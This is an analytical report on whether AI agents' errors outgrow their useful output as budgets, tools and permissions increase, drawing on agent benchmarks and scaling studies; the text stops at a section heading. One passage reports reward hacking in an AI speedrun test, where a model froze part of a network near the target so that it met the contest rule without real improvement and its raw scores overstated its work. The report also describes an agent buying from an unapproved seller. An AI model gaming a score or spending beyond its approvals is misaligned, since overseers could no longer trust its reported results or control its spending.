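# When AI agents get more resources, do their errors or their useful output grow faster?

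## What counts as more resources, and when do errors outgrow output?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, sees the result, and continues until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and, lately, buy things. How much an agent gets done depends partly on the model and partly on the computing time, tools, access to other systems and money that its owner supplies. Owners are supplying more of all four. Agents also make mistakes, so it matters whether added resources increase their useful work faster than the damage they cause.

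The answer now has financial consequences because some AI agents can spend company money. *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (PYMNTS, 2026), an article in the payments trade press, reports that firms including Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate are giving agents corporate cards. The cards let an agent pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies without an employee entering payment details each time. Businesses control the spending through limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies. Of the finance chiefs surveyed, 52% would take an autonomous system's advice on when to make payments or how to manage cash, but less than a third would let it move money between budgets.

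A resource cap, such as a spending limit, is an upper limit on anything an agent has to work with. A hard cap stops the agent, while a soft cap only sends a warning. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe an engineering team whose four-agent system had no budget limit and no live cost monitoring. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, which ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, across 21 software frameworks, from public reports dated 2023 to 2026. These incidents show that the problem recurs in independently written software, but not how common it is, because Khan searched for overruns and did not count the agents that stayed within budget.

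Governments also recommend limits, including on what agents can access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to widen its access and autonomy in phases, because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

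### The kinds of resource

An agent's compute budget is the maximum number of tokens it may read and write on a task. A token is a fragment of text, typically a word or part of a word. A tool is a function the agent can use to reach something outside the model, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, and a tool call is one use of a tool. A permission is what a tool lets the agent change, from nothing (it may read a file) to a great deal (it may move money).

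Resources are whatever an agent has to work with: compute, time, tool calls, tools, permissions, money, and copies of itself. Copies count because one design can run many times. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat each running copy as a separate agent with its own context, the text it is working from. Some resources have natural units. Ye and Tan sketch a budget for a single task as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to other programs, 10 rounds of the loop and $5 of outside spending. They compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none had a built-in budget in money.

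Permissions have no such unit, and it is easy to confuse them with money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a subscription renewal with a named supplier. If its agent then finds a cheaper seller and buys there, the purchase is within the card's limit, but nobody approved it. The limit controls only how much the agent may spend, not which seller it uses or what it buys.

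The resources agents get are shifting towards tools that let them change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act, for instance by editing files, sending emails or making payments. Tools that act accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone called the tools, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

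### Three meanings of "more errors"

Someone who reports that an agent makes more errors with a larger budget could mean that its error rate rose, so that a larger share of its actions or tasks go wrong. They could also mean that the number of errors rose, which happens at a constant error rate whenever the agent does more. Or they could mean that the loss rose, which is the total damage measured in money or some other common unit. An agent can become more accurate but make more mistakes in total because it does more, and cause far more damage because each mistake is more harmful.

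The total loss from errors depends on their number and their severity, the average damage done by one error. A wrongly booked meeting takes a minute to move, but an email to an outside party can't be unsent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, makes this point in its discussion of reversible actions. It also treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists separate factors for each. Reid and colleagues conclude that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor. An error rate alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do.

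### The loss-to-output ratio

Suppose an agent takes *N* actions. A share *e* of them go wrong, each doing *s* dollars of damage on average, and each action that goes right is worth *v* dollars. Then:

- loss = *N* · *e* · *s*
- output = *N* · (1 − *e*) · *v*
- loss ÷ output = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) · (*s* / *v*)

Errors outgrow output when this last quantity, the loss-to-output ratio, rises as resources grow.

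The ratio of damage to useful work does not depend on *N*, because doing more of the same multiplies both equally. Only two things can change the ratio. One is the odds of error, *e* / (1 − *e*), which is the number of failures per success, and the other is severity relative to value, *s* / *v*. When errors are rare, the odds are nearly the same as the error rate, but on hard tasks the two differ widely. An agent that improves from failing 80% of the time to failing 60% cuts its error rate by a quarter but its odds of error by more than half, from 4 to 1.5.

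In an invented example of the two forces opposing each other, a company gives an agent a small budget and modest permissions, then a large budget and wider permissions.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Number of errors | 5 | 20 |
| Damage per error | $20 | $200 |
| Value per success | $10 | $10 |
| Loss | $100 | $4,000 |
| Output | $950 | $9,800 |
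| Loss-to-output ratio | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The ratio rose almost fourfold even though the agent became more accurate. Better accuracy multiplied it by about 0.39, but more damaging mistakes multiplied it by 10. To keep the ratio from rising, the agent would have needed an error rate of roughly 0.5%, or about one mistake in 190 actions.

This result depends heavily on the value per success, which did not change. If the company had used the larger budget to move the agent onto work worth $100 a success, severity would have stayed at twice the value, and the ratio would have fallen to 0.04. So expensive mistakes alone don't show that errors are outgrowing output. A bookkeeper who handles bigger invoices can make bigger mistakes and still be worth promoting. The ratio gets worse when damage per error grows faster than value per success and accuracy does not improve enough to offset this.

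*N* also cancels only if the extra actions resemble the old ones, and in a runaway loop they don't. Khan describes retry loops that cost a few cents per attempt and run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Suppose the small-budget agent above finishes its 100 actions, then retries a failed request 10,000 times at five cents each. The loss rises from $100 to $600 while the output stays at $950, so the ratio goes from 0.11 to 0.63. In the formula, the ratio rises because of the error rate, not the number of actions. The error rate is now about 99%, since almost every added action was worthless. Average severity has meanwhile dropped to six cents, so a dashboard that showed only severity would make the agent appear to have improved.

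When applied to real agents, the formula must use the same unit throughout. Errors per action and errors per task differ because an agent may take a wrong action and fix it before the task ends. The value of a success is often a guess. The formula also treats a failed action as worth nothing, which undervalues work that is mostly right.

### Elasticity, averages and margins

Elasticity, a measure from economics, can be used to compare growth rates whether resources are counted in tokens, dollars or copies. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% larger budget brings 1.6% more loss and 1% more output, the elasticity of loss is 1.6 and the elasticity of output is 1. Errors outgrow output when the elasticity of loss is higher than the elasticity of output.

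For a large step, dividing logarithms gives the average elasticity. Suppose the large budget in the table was ten times the small one. Loss grew fortyfold, so its elasticity is log 40 ÷ log 10, or about 1.60. Output grew 10.3-fold, so its elasticity is about 1.01. The difference, 0.59, is the elasticity of the ratio of loss to output. If it persisted, another tenfold increase in budget would raise the ratio from 0.41 to about 1.6, and the agent would destroy more than it produced. Whether it persists has to be measured, because accuracy might improve faster at the next step, or the agent might run out of valuable things to break.

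A larger budget can be worthwhile even when the ratio rises. In the table, output minus loss is $850 on the small budget and $5,800 on the large one, so the company gains $4,950 before subtracting the cost of the extra resources. The decision depends on the marginal effect, meaning what the last addition brought. The extra 900 actions added $3,900 of loss and $8,850 of output, a marginal ratio of 0.44, which is slightly worse than the average of 0.41 but well below 1.

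Averages can hide the point at which this stops being true. If the company adds 200 more actions with still wider permissions, and 10 of them go wrong at $300 each, that step adds $3,000 of loss and $1,900 of output. The overall ratio of loss to output is now 0.60, which looks tolerable, yet the company is $1,100 worse off than if it had stopped at 1,000 actions. A manager who watches only the average will keep expanding for some time after expansion starts to lose money.

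Startups are the best-studied case of giving more resources to actors whose competence is uncertain. Economists have spent decades measuring what additional capital does for young companies and small firms, including in experiments that assigned the money at random.

### Rare and catastrophic errors

All of this relies on averages, and an average ratio is a poor guide when rare errors are catastrophic. Suppose each of an agent's successes is worth $10, but each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that costs $5 million. The expected damage is $50 per action, five times the value of a success. But a trial of 1,000 actions has about a 99% chance of containing no such error, in which case the company would record a ratio of zero and raise the budget.

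The expected ratio is the same at any number of actions, but the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 1% over 1,000 actions to 63% over 100,000. That chance matters more than the ratio for a company that could not survive a $5 million loss. It is also a reason to cap the number of actions, even when a cap would leave the ratio unchanged.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* when they tried to score agents for dependability. Following classical risk analysis, they define safety as one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the expected severity when it does. That product is the *e* · *s* of the formula above, without the volume or the value. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely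 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

On a simulated airline customer-service desk, the most recent of 15 models broke rules markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. This is decent evidence that error rates are falling, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters, since the test had 26 tasks and the standard protocol ran each of them five times. A disaster that happens once in a thousand conversations would most likely not show up in 130.

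## Does a larger compute budget make one agent more competent?

In the invented example above, an agent's error rate fell from 5% to 2% when its owner gave it more resources. Real agents often improve with a larger compute budget, but how much depends on the task, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. With the same model, a larger budget lets the agent work longer on one attempt, reading results and fixing mistakes as it goes, or make several attempts.

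Most of the evidence comes from people who test models. They normally stop an agent after a set number of tokens to keep tests affordable, so these tests have begun to understate what agents using the newest models can do.

### Equal gains for each doubling

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, raised those limits on hacking tasks and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI let each agent use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular let agents on its own tasks take up to 1,000 turns of the loop. Both condensed the record of earlier work to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

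Each time AISI doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. For around 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Attempts at that limit were still cheap, averaging about $10 and never reaching $60.

Equal gains per doubling mean that each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gains are even, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens and the last takes 25 million.

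The agent in this example becomes far more competent, as its failures per success fall from 19 to 2.3. But each failure can also waste 25 times as many tokens. If every failed attempt uses its whole budget, 100 attempts at the small budget waste 190 million tokens and yield 5 successes, or 38 million wasted tokens per success. At the large budget, they waste 3.5 billion tokens and yield 30 successes, or 117 million per success. If wasted compute is the only damage and every success has the same value, the ratio of loss to output triples even though the error rate falls from 95% to 70%. Assuming equal value may understate the large budget's output, since the tasks that agents solve only with a large budget tend to be the hard ones and may be worth more.

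AISI and Irregular plotted the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, it fell as the budget grew and then began to rise. AISI attributes the rise to extra steps that mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve at any budget.

### Longer tasks at the same success rate

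A success rate depends on which tasks the tester chose. Many testers therefore also report a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an agent completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success to the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent typically finishes several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

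AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures how much the horizon depends on the token budget. On AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% horizon at the current frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Seven times the task length for 20 times the tokens is an elasticity of log 7 ÷ log 20, or about 0.65. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range, which gives an elasticity of 0.60.

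AISI's round figures for token use imply a similar elasticity. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. Task length therefore grows 60-fold while token use grows about 1,000-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.6. The figures are only orders of magnitude, so they can't support a second decimal place. In AISI's fitted curve, task length grows more nearly in proportion to tokens than these round figures suggest.

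With an elasticity of 0.65, doubling the length of the tasks an agent can handle takes almost three times the tokens. The agent still fails one in five tasks at the longer horizon, as it did at the shorter one. So an owner can use extra compute to get fewer failures on the same tasks, or to assign longer tasks at the same failure rate. In the second case, the loss-to-output ratio depends on whether a failed 14-hour task does more damage, relative to its value, than a failed 2-hour task, which AISI did not measure.

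The 0.65 figure also isn't constant across task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

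The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplied every task's time by the same factor would not change AISI's sevenfold rise, so the elasticity is more certain than either of the horizons used to calculate it.

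Newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do. AISI had estimated that models' time horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when AISI allows 50 million tokens per task. But newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

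### Where more compute adds little

Outside hacking, the gains vary more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each agent made ten attempts at each task. In each attempt it could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers. In five of the attempts, the researchers told the agent after each submission whether the answer was right or how well it had scored. In the other five, they confirmed only that they had received the answer. A separate model ended attempts in which the agent kept submitting the same answer.

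The table compares performance at these limits with performance at the largest budget that testers commonly use.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
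| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a spread almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the mathematics set contained only 12 problems.

Compute can still matter for programming despite the small gains on the two software benchmarks. Testers already give those agents millions of tokens, so most of the improvement happens before the comparison starts. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. If that is a proportional gain, the elasticity is about 0.10, far below the 0.65 for the hacking horizon. However, the two elasticities measure different kinds of output. A horizon can grow without limit, but a success rate on a fixed set of tasks is capped at 100%, so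 it cannot rise sevenfold if it starts above about 14%.

In HealthBench, a separate model grades answers against scoring guides that doctors wrote. Scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens for every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

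Results from the two feedback conditions fit this explanation, though they are only a partial test of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents had no tools to check their answers. Submitting again added 25.2 points when the researchers told the agent whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where agents could already run code, the extra feedback made no significant difference.

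The ability to check answers evidently matters, but it isn't always enough, and agents can sometimes improve without it. On HealthBench, increasing the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only half a point, even when agents learned their score after every answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 8.3 points with no feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues' curves also cannot go down, because they credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, or used its best score on HealthBench. An agent that found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one still counted as successful. When the researchers instead scored the attempts made without feedback by their first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents reached a correct answer and then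 moved away from it. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents kept their correct answers. An owner who cannot tell which submission is best will therefore get less out of a larger budget than these curves suggest.

Some tests have even found that more computation lowers accuracy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, cites one such result from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents across many benchmarks. In most of the project's runs, accuracy fell when reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers or acts, was higher.

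This is compatible with AISI's results because the extra tokens went to different uses. McFadyen and colleagues capped each model's reasoning at 16,000 tokens before each step and varied how long the agent could continue. They chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Taking more steps gives an agent new information from its tools, while reasoning longer before a single step does not, and may lead the agent to abandon a good answer.

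Another result in the review is harder to reconcile with AISI's. In a test of ten leading agents on general tasks, neither longer reasoning nor more parallel attempts reliably helped. The researchers' explanation was that the agents stopped benefiting from further reasoning once their working memory filled up, and could not reliably identify which of several attempts had solved the task. The second problem could explain part of the disagreement, because AISI's scoring credited a correct submission even if the agent had not identified it as correct.

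### Budgets that agents leave unused

Raising a limit changes nothing if the agent stops well before reaching it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, set separate limits on web-research agents' search-engine queries and page visits. The table shows their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

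| Limit per tool | Agent sees what remains? | Searches used | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

The agent used 14 of the 100 searches available to it. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped because it believed it had a sufficient answer or was stuck, and it didn't know how many searches it had left. So they added a few lines after every tool result showing how many calls of each kind the agent had used and had left, plus brief advice at the start on how to use them. The agent with this display and a limit of 10 did as well as the agent without it and a limit of 100, and cost about 31% less. Accuracy reached 14.6% with the display and a limit of 100. Two other models also improved, by 1.0 and 1.8 points.

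These are small differences between low scores. The averages vary by about a point from run to run, so 12.6% and 12.8% are effectively the same result. When the limit rose from 30 to 100, accuracy rose by 2.1 points even though the agent made only about half a search more per question. Either a few questions benefited from many more searches, or some of that gain is noise.

The measured benefit of extra resources depends on whether one counts the budget limit or what the agent actually uses. The limit rose tenfold and accuracy rose by 22%, an elasticity of 0.09. But resource use per question less than doubled, and the elasticity with respect to use is 0.31. An experiment that changes only the limit can therefore make extra resources look nearly useless, or nearly harmless, when the agent used few of them.

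Agents newer than Liu and colleagues' 2025 models still stop early. When METR gave such agents thousands of dollars each in 2026, it had to prompt them to continue, because they often declared themselves finished without having tried very hard.

### When people become the better buy

That experiment tested the expenditure horizon, a measure METR proposed in July 2026. It is the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same improvement for the same money. It applies to optimisation problems, in which the aim is to improve a score as much as possible, and is found by plotting improvement against dollars spent for both the agent and people. The agent's curve rises quickly and then flattens, while the human curve rises more slowly but keeps rising. The agent achieves more for the money below the budget at which the curves cross, and people achieve more above it. If an agent's returns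 no longer diminished faster than people's, the curves might never cross, and the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

If an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice doesn't necessarily double the gain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot can reach only the low branches, while the person can reach the whole tree. The robot quickly picks all the apples it can reach, so a second run finds none left, but the person's rate of picking hasn't changed. An agent's advantage therefore depends on how much work earlier agents have done on a problem, not on how much people have done. A better AI model is like a taller robot, which has new apples to pick for a while.

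METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes through 82 records. To estimate how human progress grew with labour, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' recollections. This gave around 16 hours of labour for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost stayed surprisingly stable as the records fell. METR thinks the figure is probably an underestimate because it leaves out background reading and idle thinking.

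For the agent curves, six models started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 processors for experiments. METR then re-tested each solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance.

Four of the six models made real gains, with expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also appeared to make progress, but their gains were noise and vanished on re-testing. The best results were speed-ups of about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speed-up.

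The contest's maintainer also told METR which changes would be acceptable in the shared code. The maintainer would have merged seven of the ten main changes by the two best models, but these seven accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the network once the score came within about 0.001 of the target. This met the contest's condition but was so specific to that target that it would be of little use elsewhere. METR regards such changes as a special case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The accepted changes included a faster way of loading data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one", but many of the others adjusted numerical settings.

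After re-testing and review, $10,000 of agent work yielded usable improvements of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The agents' raw scores had overstated their output at each stage, which is a serious problem for anyone who sets the next budget based on the last score. Such overstatement depends on the checker, meaning whatever decides that work is acceptable, as well as on the agent.

The horizons are rough estimates. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, but $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. METR's setup was also inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would move the agents' curves to the left but, in METR's view, would probably not raise the largest speed-up they reached. The starting code already included some earlier agents' work, so a few of the easiest improvements had been made before the test began. The results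 also cover only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

### From test scores to finished work

In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had already warned that its previous tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours.

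Models made less progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results compare models rather than budgets, but AISI found a similar split between tasks where an agent can check its work and tasks where it can't.

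*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's research staff, some of whom were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Heavy spending did not make the agents reliable at everything, but the figures can't show what the money added because they include no comparison at lower spending.

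*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. AISI's 14 hours therefore should not be read as 14 hours of an ordinary job.

Two studies of programmers measured errors and output when whole organisations used more AI. Neither varied an agent's compute budget, so they bear on the question only indirectly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

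Since the error rate stayed level, the loss-to-output ratio would have too, provided that each bad change did no more damage than before. This is the most encouraging field evidence available, but reverted changes include only the mistakes that someone noticed and thought worth undoing. Developers told to double their number of changes can also split their work into smaller ones, which raises the count without producing more software.

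The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Together, those figures give an elasticity of releases relative to activity of about 0.25. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either.

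## Do mistakes pile up as an agent works longer?

An agent that works longer takes more steps, and it can make a mistake at each one. It may work longer because its task is longer and has more parts to get right, or because it has more time for the same task and can spend some of that time fixing mistakes. Errors may accumulate differently in these two cases, and most of the theory concerns longer tasks.

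### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, measured in human time. To succeed, the agent has to get through every minute, so its chance of success decays with task length in the way a radioactive sample does. Its 50% time horizon, *T*, is its half-life:

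success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model is 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. With that horizon, Ord's formula gives 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% on tasks of just under 24 minutes. The ratio of failures to successes rises from 0.25 at 8.7 hours to 1 at 27 hours and 3 at 54 hours. If a failed task does damage in proportion to its value, the ratio of losses to useful output grows twelvefold between 8.7 and 54 hours, while the task gets only about six times longer.

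The same arithmetic works with steps in place of minutes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a derivation by Sinha and colleagues for a task with *n* independent steps, each with a chance *ε* of error. The longest task the agent completes half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps, or 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles this length, so small improvements in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible.

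Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant risk of failure would make it about a third as long. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk would imply. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but that pooling results from people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

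### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number *k* to the formula: success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk was probably not constant and put the typical *k* for AI models at about 0.6.

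For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two assumptions give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 8.7 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 108 hours | 6% | 20% |

If the risk of failure falls as an agent works longer, its prospects are better on very long tasks but worse where high reliability is needed. The 99% horizon, the length of task the agent completes 99% of the time, shrinks from 24 minutes to 84 seconds.

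It isn't clear from the data which curve to use. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one, and each fitted better for seven models. But Ord estimates that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each curve was fitted without one family of tasks and then used to predict the results for that family. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic did about equally well.

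METR also found that occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the estimates. When it replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell despite the better results because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply.

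In a 2025 footnote, Ord raised a deeper problem with inferring a falling risk from these curves, because long tasks and short tasks are different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 1%. Then 25.5% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 4% of the surviving runs fail in the fifth, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed. The risk appears to fall sixfold even though it stays constant within each task.

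Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. No Weibull or logistic curve fitted to single runs, however precise the data, can rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the risk is constant, two runs of a 10-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a 20-hour task that is equally difficult per hour. The chance that both 10-hour runs succeed should then equal the chance of success on the 20-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the risk is rising with length.

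When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no analysis showed a falling risk. In the newer of two data releases, the main analysis pointed to a rising risk for nine of ten leading models. The result was three of five when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, and none of ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The evidence for a rising risk is therefore fragile, but Hamilton's evidence for a falling risk is now weak too. The half-life formula is still a reasonable rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but it is a poor guide to 99% reliability.

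### Errors that an agent can undo

Ord's formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent that mistypes a file name can correct it at the next step. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step. With no repair, 0.98^100, or 13%, of runs are still correct after 100 steps. Now suppose that an agent that has gone wrong has a 10% chance per step of finding and fixing the error. The share of correct runs falls until as many runs recover at each step as go wrong:

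share correct = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + error rate) = 0.10 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 83%

The share of correct runs reaches 85% by step 20 and then barely changes, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The odds of being wrong settle at the error rate divided by the repair rate, which is 0.2 here, so either halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate raises the share of correct runs to 91%. Without repair, halving the error rate would still leave only 37% of runs correct after 100 steps.

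This stability holds only for reversible errors. If one error in ten is permanent, such as a deleted database with no backup, repair only delays the decline, and about 69% of runs are correct after 100 steps and 11% after 1,000. Fixing an error also doesn't undo what happened before the fix. At a 10% repair rate, the average error lasts ten steps, which is long enough for an agent to send several wrong emails.

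The repair rate depends on whether the agent finds out about its mistakes. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three open models working with files and databases. In one task, the agent must create two files in a folder that does not yet exist, though the instructions don't say so. An agent that tries to write the files gets an error message, and can create the folder and try again. In another task, the database contains several irrelevant tables. An agent that queries the wrong one may get a plausible number and no warning.

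Whether extra steps help therefore depends on feedback. An agent that can see its errors mostly uses extra time to recover from them, which fits AISI's finding that compute helps most when agents can check their work. When errors go unnoticed, the agent repairs almost none of them, and each extra step only adds risk. Agents don't always recover even from visible errors, since Roig lists inconsistent recovery among the models' recurring failures. Roig's runs were also limited to 20 rounds, so an agent that wasted too many on failed tool calls could run out before finishing.

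### When earlier work makes later steps harder

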